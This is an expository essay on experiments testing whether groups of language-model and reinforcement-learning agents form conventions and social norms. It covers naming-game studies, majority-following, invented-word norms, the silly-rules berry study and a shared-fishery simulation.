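Researchers study how conventions form with the *naming game*, in which agents have to find a common word for an object. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) traces it from Lewis to Luc Steels's experiments with artificial agents in the 1990s and a mathematical model by Baronchelli and colleagues in 2006. In the minimal version, each agent keeps a list of words, which is empty at first. Each round goes as follows:

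1. The program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer has that word on its list, both agents delete all their other words.
4. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

The table shows how four agents, A to D, might reach agreement in six rounds.

| Round | Speaker and hearer | Word | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
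|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | ka (new) | ka | ka | empty | empty |
| 2 | C to D | lo (new) | ka | ka | lo | lo |
| 3 | B to C | ka | ka | ka | lo, ka | lo |
| 4 | C to A | ka | ka | ka | ka | lo |
| 5 | A to D | ka | ka | ka | ka | lo, ka |
| 6 | D to B | ka | ka | ka | ka | ka |

In round 4, C knew two words and happened to say "ka". If it had said "lo", A would have added that word, three agents would have known each word, and "lo" could easily have become the convention.

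These agents don't record who said what, predict which word the next partner will use, or know how many agents there are. They still end up using the same word, so a shared word alone is not evidence that agents model each other.

### Twenty-four copies of a language model

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents play a version of this game. Each group consisted of copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 (all with 70 billion weights), or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard group had 24 agents and a pool of ten letters. In each interaction, the program picked two agents at random, and both named a letter at the same time. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points; otherwise, each lost 50. The agents received no reward for agreement across the whole group.

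The prompt gave the agent these rules and told it to maximise its own points. It also listed both players' letters and the points for the agent's last five interactions, along with the agent's score over those interactions. It described a game of 100 rounds with one partner, "Player 2", and never mentioned a group, although the partner changed at random. The letters appeared in a new random order each time.

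At first, the agents' letters rarely matched. By round 15, a single letter had become dominant in groups of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, which took longer. A round is as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent had played about 30 times by then. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on a letter in about the same number of rounds.

The share of matching letters rose along much the same curve as in the minimal naming game, which Ashery and colleagues averaged over 10,000 simulated runs. This supports their claim that pairwise encounters are enough to produce a common letter. But agents in the minimal game have no model of their partners, so the similar curve is not evidence that the language models had one.

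The agents' individual choices are more informative. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between two letters, Q and M, they repeated their letter 99% of the time after a successful first meeting and switched to their partner's letter 97% of the time after a failed one. An agent's choice therefore depended on what its partner had done. However, switching is a poor plan for the game the prompt describes, because if Player 2 also switched, the two would swap letters and fail to match again. Switching works better in a group, where the next partner is usually a different agent.

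### A preference that an empty memory does not reveal

When the agents could choose from all 26 letters, their groups consistently settled on A. A single Llama 3 agent with an empty memory already picked A far more often than any other letter, so these groups had very nearly agreed from the start.

The choice between Q and M is harder to explain this way. Ashery and colleagues asked agents with empty memories to choose between the two letters, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models, and found no significant preference in any model. Yet most groups settled on M. The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on one letter and added a *committed minority*, agents that always used the other letter. The last two columns give the number of committed agents needed to overturn a group's agreement on each letter.

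| Model | First choice was M | Runs that M won | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The committed "minority" ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, so at the upper end it was a majority. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

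Ashery and colleagues call the groups' preference for M a *collective bias* and trace it to the agents' third meeting. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. With M and Q swapped in its history, the agent chose Q in only 45%. The single agents' preference therefore showed only when they had something in memory. Experimenters who want to know what preferences agents bring to a group should test them alone, both with invented histories and with none.

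Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best case for a real convention in this study. One letter won 26 times and the other 14, and each, once established, held until about a fifth of the group opposed it. Even the collective bias is doubtful for this model and pair of letters, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

### Did the models already know the answer?

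Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have reproduced research in their training data. They gave 14 models a description of the game and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified it as a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that the players would settle on one action. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code made agents keep only the last word that matched, so the design itself made later matches on that word more likely.

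In a *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that every model they tested took the description to mean a two-player game and, when asked, said it had a single opponent. If agents had kept using the first letter that succeeded, as the models advised, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. An agent that was only reproducing an outcome it already knew would also not give way to a committed minority.

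The reply seems right about the main point. A model may know a lot about coordination games, but it can't have learned from a textbook whether Q or M will win. Its knowledge may help explain why it tries to match its partner, though the points in the prompt explain that too. On the deletion of words, a later study from the same group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), is more helpful. In that study, an agent's memory simply loses its oldest interaction when a new one comes in, and nearly all the groups still agreed.

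A shared preference for one of the options is a more serious rival explanation, because it needs no knowledge of the game at all. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that an agent on its own picks option *i*. Two copies that have never interacted will then match with probability

Σᵢ *pᵢ*².

Two copies of a model that have not interacted will pick the same letter 10% of the time if they choose among ten equally likely letters. If they share a favourite letter and each picks it 90% of the time, they will match about 81% of the time. Only agreement above the rate expected without interaction can be a result of interaction.

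### Shuffling, repeating and mixing

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows how easily a shared preference can be mistaken for a convention. Twelve open models played the naming game in groups of 24 with ten names, and ten of the models usually formed a convention. But every agent saw the names in the same order, and the groups seemed to agree without negotiation. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth agreed in two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long.

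Even with shuffled lists, the groups agreed between 2 and 28 times faster than the minimal naming game. Bin Tareaf concludes that the copies shared a preference for certain names, wherever those names stood in the list, and that they did some negotiating once the order of the list no longer helped them agree. The results also depended on the prompt. Agents running a small Llama 3.1 model never formed a convention with the standard prompt, but always did when the prompt made them self-interested. Phi-3 agents formed one in 90% of runs, but in none when a table replaced the sentence describing the agent's persona.

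Ashery and colleagues and Flint and colleagues also shuffled the list, which removes a preference for the first position but not for a particular name. Ashery and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of random six-character strings between which a single agent showed almost no preference. The groups agreed on one string, but again favoured some strings over others. A stricter control would give each agent a private code, so that what one agent reads as M another reads as Q, with the program translating between them. A shared preference for M would then lead the agents to choose different underlying options.

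Another control is to repeat the experiment and see whether different options win. With the pool of ten letters, different letters won in different runs of the Ashery study, though some won far more often than others. Flint and colleagues ran each of 11 pairs of words 1,000 times with groups of 24. To make this practical, they recorded each model's probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate the agents. A meeting between two agents with two words has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five meetings has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states.

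As the groups grew, one word won more often, until it won every time a group agreed. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but their effects average out in a larger one, leaving the tendencies that all the copies share to decide it. Those tendencies can differ from an agent's first choice. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

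Anagnou and Salge count a pattern as a norm only if similar groups can arrive at different ones, so a word that wins in every group would not qualify. They compare norms to sharecropping in India, where a landowner and a labourer divide the harvest. In a survey of more than 300 villages, nearly everyone in a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The letters in the Ashery study meet this standard, but only weakly because of the collective bias.

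This standard is stricter than Lewis's, which requires that the agents would follow another rule if the others did. An experimenter can test for that by starting a group on the option it would not normally choose. Llama 3 groups chose M in all 40 runs, but when Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with Q, the group stayed with Q. Precedent was therefore enough to sustain either letter, although a single committed agent among 48 could overturn Q. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q switched to M without any committed agents, so precedent does not fully explain why they used M.

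Neither Ashery and colleagues nor Flint and colleagues mixed different models in one group, though Ashery and colleagues suggest this as future work. The words "her" and "his" would be good ones to test in a mixed group. Groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same first preference. If a group of Qwen and GPT-4o agents agreed on either word, some agents would have to adopt a word that groups of their own model usually reject. Mixing would not remove every shared preference, because companies train their models on similar text.

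### A thousand agents without a reward

In August 2026, the website ScienceAlert published *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026). The study behind it appeared in *Science Advances* and had circulated since 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia). Half the agents in a group started with one option, such as "k", and the other half with another, such as "z". The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

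De Marzo and colleagues used a control much like the private code. They kept swapping the two labels at random, so that a preference for "k" would help both options equally. This worked for meaningless letters but not for "yes" and "no", because the models preferred "yes" too strongly.

Let *m* be the first option's lead, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picked the first option was close to

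*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* is the *majority force*. If *β* is 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. If *β* is 1 and 60% of the group support an option, the agent picks it about 60% of the time, so the majority has no tendency to grow. If *β* is 3, the agent picks it 77% of the time, and a small lead turns into a large one.

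Complete agreement requires a stronger force in a larger group. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*). In a group of *N* agents, the expected number of dissenters is therefore about *N* times that, which is below one only if

*β* > ½ ln *N*.

*β* has to exceed about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. Most models' majority force also weakened as the group grew. Llama 3 70B reached its limit at about 30 agents, GPT-4o at about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size in the study. The evidence at that size is thin, because GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement comes from a single run.

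Group size therefore has a different effect here than in the naming game. There, agents see only their own last few meetings but can still agree in very large groups, and the winning word becomes easier to predict as the group grows. When agents see everyone's choices, they may never agree if the group is too large. One possible reason is that a narrow majority is hard to spot in a long list, but De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks.

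None of the agents gained anything by matching the others, so they had no coordination problem and the result is not a convention in Lewis's sense. It does show that most of the models tended to follow a majority without any incentive to, presumably because of their training. It is less clear whether they treated the list as the choices of other agents. The standard prompt called the others "friends", and the more capable models behaved much the same when it said "people". Presenting the same list as the results of coin tosses would show whether the mention of other agents mattered. Öz also notes that the agents did not have to divide work, pursue a common goal or resist a majority that was wrong.

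### Message formats and division of work

Suppose five language-model agents run a warehouse and all write their handover notes in the order "crate, aisle, time". To find out whether this format is a convention, an experimenter can check whether it was arbitrary at the start, whether it was stable later, whether newcomers learned it, and whether an agent that abandons it does worse.

To check that the order was arbitrary, the experimenter can ask separate copies of the model to write a handover note before they have seen one. If nearly all of them put the crate first, the order probably came from training, as many formats will, because language models are trained on millions of documents that share a few formats. A division of work can also have a cause other than precedent. If one robot always lifts and another always drives, the first may just have the stronger arm. If precedent decides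 the roles, repeated runs with identical robots should end with different robots lifting.

Stability requires the group to keep its format when the tasks change and when one or two agents start using another. The experimenter has to read the notes, because agents can reach a high success rate without a common format. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) compared two kinds of group in which neural networks learned to communicate. When every agent both spoke and listened, the group developed one language. When half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, each speaker used its own symbols and the listeners learned them all. Both kinds of group reached a success rate of 95%.

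A newcomer should use the group's format after seeing some notes but not before, and a copy of that newcomer should learn a different format in a different group. The Llama 3.1 agents would do well on this test. An agent with an empty memory that joined a group using M would choose M about half the time at its first meeting and, based on the choices that Ashery and colleagues recorded, about 97% of the time at its second. How agents learned a language may affect how easily newcomers can pick it up. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) describes simulations by Li and Bowling in which speakers who dealt with several listeners in turn developed languages that were easier to teach.

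When agents divide work, a newcomer has to work out what the others are leaving undone, not just copy them. A robot that joins a group with four drivers and no lifter should lift, even though every robot it can see is driving. Learning a role is therefore better evidence than learning a word that an agent has a model of the others, because it can learn a word by copying.

The loss from abandoning a shared practice has to be measured both for an agent that changes alone and for a whole group that changes together. In the naming game, an agent that abandons the common letter alone loses 50 points at each meeting instead of gaining 100, but the group could change letters together and lose nothing once everyone had switched. If the warehouse did worse even after all five agents had changed their format, the old format was better in itself. If an agent can change its format alone without any loss,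 the others do not depend on it. This could often happen with language models, which can read "aisle, time, crate" as easily as the old format. The same comparison would help interpret the "hold" and "veto" messages that some deployed agents exchange. An agent may also lose by leaving because the others disapprove, and then the group may have a norm as well as a convention.

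## Is the agent following a norm that nobody wrote into it?

A warehouse robot may follow its group's format for handover notes because the others complain when it doesn't. If so, it shows the fifth Fraunhofer indicator, adaptation to norms that have emerged in a group and do not reduce to hard-coded rules.

With older agents, an engineer could often check whether a norm had been written in by reading the program. A delivery robot's queueing was hard-coded if somebody had written "wait behind the robot in front" into its code. Nobody writes such a line for a language model, but the model is trained on many descriptions of queues and complaints about people who jump them. An agent that runs on it may therefore wait its turn the first time it meets other agents, before they could have influenced it. Politeness, equal shares and keeping promises raise the same problem, since these norms emerged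 in human groups and the agent learned them from text.

An agent can also get a norm from its prompt or its training rewards, and Darius and colleagues don't say which of these sources count as hard-coding. A more useful test is whether the agent behaved differently before it met the group, and whether it would change again if the group's norm changed.

### What others do and what they approve of

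Bicchieri's definition of a social norm includes two expectations, one about what others will do and one about what they approve of. An experimenter can vary the two separately. Suppose again that ten agents share a budget of computing time, and the rule is that each uses no more than a tenth. The experimenter shows one agent a log in which the others either stay within a tenth or take more, and a survey in which they say either that everyone ought to stay within a tenth or that each may use what it likes. Taking more helps the agent finish its own tasks, and nobody can see how much it takes.

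| Policy | Others comply and say one ought to | Others comply but don't mind | Others take more but say one ought not to | Others take more and don't mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | complies | complies | complies | complies |
| Imitator | complies | complies | takes more | takes more |
| Reward maximiser | takes more | takes more | takes more | takes more |
| Norm-follower | complies | takes more | takes more | takes more |

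The imitator follows what Bicchieri calls a *descriptive norm*, which depends only on what others do. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) gives fashion trends as an example.

The reward maximiser's row assumes that the other agents can't see who took too much. If they could, and they fined the reward maximiser whenever they disapproved, a large enough fine would make it comply in the first and third cases. If only agents that comply themselves fined others, the reward maximiser would comply only in the first case, as the norm-follower does.

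Real agents will comply in some runs and not in others, so the experimenter needs a number. Let *c* be the share of runs in which the agent complies. The effect that only the combination of both expectations produces is

(*c*[both] − *c*[approval only]) − (*c*[compliance only] − *c*[neither]).

This score is 1 for the norm-follower in the table and 0 for the other three. An agent might comply in 80% of runs with both expectations, 30% with only the expectation of approval, 35% with only the expectation of compliance, and 25% with neither. Expecting compliance then raises its rate by 50 points if it also expects approval and by 10 points if it doesn't, so it scores 50 − 10 = 40 percentage points. An agent that becomes 20 points more compliant for each expectation, regardless of the other, scores zero.

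An agent that complies in all four cases may be acting out of habit, but it could also be following an instruction in its prompt or a moral rule. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that moral norms are often considered unconditional, so an agent following one could comply in every case. A language model that always shares fairly could be doing so for any of these reasons.

Language models also tend to obey whatever is in their prompt, so an agent might treat the word "ought" in the survey as an order. As a control, the experimenter could attribute the same answers to agents that have no share in the budget. These answers should have much less influence on an agent that is following a norm.

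Just asking agents what they expect would be easier but less informative. *Self-interested behaviour as a social norm* (2020) reports a strong correlation between expectations and behaviour in an experiment with 200 people. But people who behave selfishly may expect selfishness because they assume others are like them, in which case their behaviour explains their expectations.

The experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* comes fairly close to this design. Six models voted on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that the colleagues it had asked all preferred the other. The researchers kept the colleagues' opinions fixed, changed one sentence about the situation, and ran each condition 120 times.

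Making the vote public increased conformity in four models, and telling the models that the vote would count in a performance review increased it in five. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a public vote but reacted strongly to the review. Four models conformed more when they would go on working with the same colleagues. Of the other two, the larger Llama model could not have conformed more, because it already conformed in every run when the vote was public. Five models also conformed more when their colleagues had better information from inspecting the room's lighting and wall colour.

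A performance review gives a selfish voter a reason to conform, so a model that responds to one may be acting like the reward maximiser facing a fine. The effect of a public vote alone suggests norm-following more strongly. But the prompts never included how the colleagues thought the model *ought* to vote, so the experiment did not vary the normative expectation. Adding one sentence to the prompt would vary it, by telling the model that the colleagues all prefer the banana but believe everyone should vote for their own favourite. An imitator would then vote for the banana, while an agent that follows the colleagues' norm would vote for the apple, its own favourite.

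### Invented words as a password

An arbitrary norm is a cleaner test than fairness or politeness. An agent is unlikely to have learned it from text, and following it has no benefit of its own, so the agent's only reason to follow it is that the group does.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language-model agent could learn such norms when it joined a group. Two agents that already knew the norm discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer, in three rounds per question. One norm was to begin every message with the invented word "gramblix", and another was to write "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning. If not, they replied only "No response." The newcomer, a small Gemma model with 4 billion weights, mostly watched at first and took part more over time.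 It answered more questions correctly when the others talked to it, so it had a good reason to learn the norm.

Newcomers with only a memory of the last ten discussions largely failed to learn the norms, and those running on a Claude Sonnet model did little better. The prompt encouraged newcomers to re-establish dialogue if others were unwilling to talk, but did not mention a possible hidden rule. They may therefore have failed partly because they did not suspect a rule, as people who join a new group usually do.

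Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages before the others saw them. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, the messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Norms that required inserting a symbol or a fixed word were the easiest, at 61%, while those that required using a word an exact number of times were followed only 17% of the time. In one set-up, Qwen followed the norm 62% of the time when it was to begin messages with "gramblix", but less than 2% of the time when the word was "zorbax". A model that had grasped the rule "begin with the group's word" should follow it about equally often with either word.

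Some of the 48 norms are not very arbitrary for a chatbot, such as starting with a greeting, writing "Great question!" and using the phrase "As an AI language model". Models complied most often with the norm of writing at least three paragraphs, which many models do anyway. The invented words avoid this problem. For the other norms, a researcher would need to subtract how often the model did the same thing before it met the group.

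To see whether the models could tell a norm from a personal quirk, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. The set-ups that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, but the model described it as also requiring a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

The result depends partly on what the researchers asked for. The simplest editor was told to make the message consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations, so copying the quirks was a reasonable way to obey. Another editor compared successful messages with rejected ones and was told to find the smallest rule that explained the difference. It still copied some quirks, though fewer, which is better evidence that the model had trouble working out what the group enforced.

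Making the quirks use up limited message space did not help. Wynn and colleagues capped messages at 200 words and gave the group members habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, the newcomer's accuracy and its compliance with the norm both fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when they lose something by copying. By the earlier table, these systems behave more like imitators than norm-followers.

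### The harmless berry

Agents trained by reinforcement learning start with no knowledge of human norms, so they cannot be recalling them. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) uses such agents to study why human societies have so many *silly rules*, the paper's term for rules with no obvious purpose, such as those about clothing or forbidden foods.

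Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, gathered berries of many colours in a simulated field. Each berry was worth 4 points, and there were enough for everyone. Pink berries were poisonous. Starting a hundred time steps after an agent ate one, each berry it ate was worth only 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the harm.

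Agents could also zap each other, which cost the zapper 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three conditions:

- *No rules*: zapping never paid.
- *Important rule*: an agent that ate a poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, though it could not see this itself. Zapping a marked agent brought the zapper a net gain of 15 points.
- *Silly rule*: the same, except that eating one kind of harmless berry also left a mark.

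Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They did learn to avoid it under the important rule, because the punishment came much sooner than the poison's effect. Groups with this rule also earned more in total, even though each justified zap lowered the group's total by 20 points (15 gained and 35 lost).

Adding the silly rule helped further. The agents spent less time poisoned, and later in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with only the important rule, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found significantly higher total earnings with the silly rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the result for the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The advantage in earnings was temporary because punishing agents for eating harmless food is wasteful once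 everyone has learned to avoid the poison.

Köster and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between enforcing and complying. Chasing and zapping a marked agent takes the same skill whatever the agent ate, so practice with one rule helps with the other. Agents have to learn to avoid a forbidden berry separately for each colour, and they do so only after others have become good at punishing. This is because eating the harmless forbidden berry gains an agent at most 4 points and being caught loses it 35, so a selfish agent should stop once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%.

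Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.79 with the important rule and −0.39 with the silly rule, though the weaker correlation could be chance with 15 populations. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier account of the work, reports that the silly rule tended to help more when the poison took longer to act or there were more kinds of berry. Some groups with only the important rule relapsed into zapping agents that had done nothing wrong, but groups with the silly rule did not.

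The harmless berry also helps in judging the fifth indicator. It tastes the same as the others and has no ill effects, so agents can only have learned to avoid it from the group's punishments, not from a rule written into their policies. But the researchers wrote the taboo into the environment and made punishing offenders profitable, so the norm did not emerge in the group. The agents that learned from public sanctions are stronger evidence for this indicator, because their groups settled on which colour to punish.

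In one part of the experiment, Köster and colleagues switched off learning and put each agent alone in an otherwise empty room with one object for up to 30 time steps. Agents trained with the silly rule still avoided the harmless forbidden berry, although no other agent was there to see them eat it. By Bicchieri's standard, this looks more like a habit that the group instilled than a preference that depends on what others expect. The evidence is not conclusive, because other agents were always present during training, and an agent may have acted as if one could appear in the room.

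### After the demonstrator leaves

A related measure is how much of its behaviour an agent picked up from someone else. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape. Agents gained 1 point for each sphere they visited in the right order and lost 1 point for each mistake. The order changed from task to task. The agents did not know it, but an expert that did was sometimes present.

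The *cultural-transmission score* compares the agent's results in three situations. Let *A*(full) be its score when the expert stays for the whole task, *A*(half) its score when the expert disappears halfway, *A*(solo) its score alone, and *E* the expert's own score. Then

CT = ½ × [*A*(full) − *A*(solo)] / *E* + ½ × [*A*(half) − *A*(solo)] / *E*.

Suppose the expert scores 20.

| Agent | Expert stays | Expert leaves halfway | Alone | CT |
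|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows how to find the order | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows the expert but remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers, both imperfectly | 18 | 16 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The third agent scores ½ × 16/20 + ½ × 14/20 = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75. The second agent gets the same score, even though the third has learned something lasting and the second has not, so researchers should publish the three results along with the score.

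A high score does not prove that the agent copied the expert, because the expert's presence might only prompt the agent to start exploring. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore gave each task two equally good solutions, the correct order and its reverse, and had the expert demonstrate one of them at random. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the study, the agent consistently went in the same direction as the expert, even after the expert had left. The direction is arbitrary, like the choice of a word in the naming game, so the match is good evidence of copying.

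In a simple version of the task, the score rose to 0.75 during training as the agent learned to follow the expert, and then approached 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 because the agent had learned to find the order by experimenting and no longer needed the expert. Training on gradually harder tasks prevented this fall. The best agent scored 0.85 on new tasks with four spheres, where the demonstrations were recordings of a human player. Agents learned nothing if they had no memory or if their training lacked an extra signal that pushed them to track the expert's position.

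The same formula could measure how far a language-model agent has picked up a norm, using the rate of compliance instead of points. Suppose everyone in a group starts messages with a greeting, so that *E* is 100%. An agent that greets 90% of the time on its own, and 95% of the time in both sessions with the group, scores 0.05 because it already greeted almost as often alone. An agent that never writes "gramblix" alone, but does so 60% of the time in a group that requires it and continues after the group has left, scores 0.6.

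However, an agent should not always keep following a norm after the group leaves. Unlike a skill, which should outlast the teacher, a norm in Bicchieri's sense applies only where others share it. If the second agent stopped writing "gramblix" as soon as the group left, its rate over the whole session would be 30% and its score would fall to 0.45, even though stopping was sensible. To find out whether it had forgotten the norm or only set it aside, the experimenter would have to bring the group back.

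### A policy for the lake

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies norms that come from language-model agents themselves, unlike the norms discussed so far. The agents played villagers who fish in a shared lake and make their own policy for it. A villager who catches too little starves, but the fish run out if the village catches too much.

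Each agent could see the others' fishing effort (a number from 0 to 1) and total earnings. It was not given the formula that linked effort to catches, or the rate at which fish reproduced, so it could not calculate the best effort directly. In every round, agents chose their effort and could pay to punish someone. They then revised their personal strategies, proposed policies for the village and voted on the proposals. The winning text went into every agent's prompt for the next round.

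Gupta and colleagues used a two-by-two design. Fish reproduced slowly (a growth rate of 0.2) or quickly (0.6), and the villagers began with altruistic or selfish strategies, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". They also ran mixed villages. They ran each combination ten times for up to 50 rounds, and a run ended early if the fish ran out or a villager starved.

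With slow growth, villages of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer if they started out altruistic, while those of smaller models collapsed early either way. With fast growth, DeepSeek-R1 villages often lasted all 50 rounds and did significantly better than those of every other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o villages lasted about 30 rounds whatever their initial strategies. Some altruistic villages of smaller models fished so little that villagers starved. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival with fast growth, while the share of altruists accounted for only 2%.

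The policies changed over time. In one DeepSeek-R1 village, the policy at first had everyone fishing at full effort. By round 10 it had lowered effort to 0.6, and by round 50 it set a range of 0.6 to 0.65, with penalties. A GPT-4o village took until round 30 to reach 0.6.

To find out which parts of the set-up mattered, Gupta and colleagues tested three of the models without the shared policy, without the information about other villagers' success, or without both. Villages with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from successful neighbours lasted barely longer, at 17.6, while those with only the shared policy lasted 27.1. With selfish initial strategies, they lasted 38.2.

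The villages therefore did best with a policy that every agent could read. This makes the study weak evidence of adaptation in the fifth indicator's sense. The agents decided the policy's content, but a program then wrote it into their prompts with an instruction to take it into account. An agent that obeys such a policy may be following instructions, as it would if a human had written the policy. The villages did badly in the version without a shared policy, which is closer to the indicator because agents had to learn from what others did.

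Survival is also an indirect measure of whether agents follow a norm. A villager might fish less because the policy says so, because its neighbours do, or because it has noticed that the fish are running out. To test how much the text itself matters, researchers could give one villager a different policy and tell it that the others had not received it. If the villager also knew the others' policy and followed that instead, it would be following the village's norm and not just its prompt.

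### Recognising a broken rule

Many evaluations of norms in language models do not require the model to follow a norm. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips based on them. The stories were about knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. In some, a character followed the norm, with or without being praised. In others, a character broke it, and other people said nothing, gave gentle advice or scolded them. Sometimes a bystander was scolded for not objecting.

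Each model answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was, whether anyone had broken it and whether anyone punished bystanders for failing to punish. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL gave the expected answers more than 96% of the time for the written stories. All the models did worse with images, and they had the most trouble with complex norms such as punishing bystanders who fail to punish. GPT-4o had also written the stories, which may have given it an advantage.

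These results show that models can apply common human norms to a story about people. They don't show that a model would itself wait in a queue if it were in a hurry, or that it could learn a norm it had never read about. The newcomers in the discussion group, by contrast, had to notice that a rule existed, work out what it was from a series of refusals, and change their own messages.

Recognition tests could at least rule out recall by reversing familiar norms. Suppose a story is set in a village where visitors walk in and then knock on the inside of the door, and neighbours frown at anyone who knocks before entering. A model that relies on norms from its training data will blame the visitor who walks in first. If it blames the one who knocks first, it has used the neighbours' reactions to identify the norm, but the experimenter would still have to make it act as a visitor to see whether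 it follows the norm.

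## Can a group be organised in a way that its members do not show alone?

An intervention test requires control over an agent's partners, messages or rules. Investigators lack that control when they have only the logs of a finished run, or when a company won't let outsiders modify the agents. They can still look in the whole group's behaviour for structure that no single agent's record contains.

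### Two robots and two doors

Suppose two guard robots each flip a coin to choose between the left and right doors of a building. A visitor wants to know whether both doors have a guard. Seeing only one robot doesn't help, because the other is equally likely to be at either door, so the visitor has to see both.

The answer is the *exclusive-or* of the two positions, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Lowe and colleagues used mutual information to compare messages with actions. Here it is 0 bits between either robot's position and the answer, but 1 bit between the pair of positions and the answer. That 1 bit is *synergy*, information that sources give together but not separately. *Redundancy* is information that each source gives by itself. If the robots always stood at the same door, seeing either one would tell the visitor which door was unguarded.

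*Partial information decomposition* splits the information that two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ give about a target *Y* into redundancy *R*, synergy *S*, and the parts *U*₁ and *U*₂ that only one source gives:

*I*(*X*₁; *Y*) = *U*₁ + *R*

*I*(*X*₂; *Y*) = *U*₂ + *R*

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *R* + *S*

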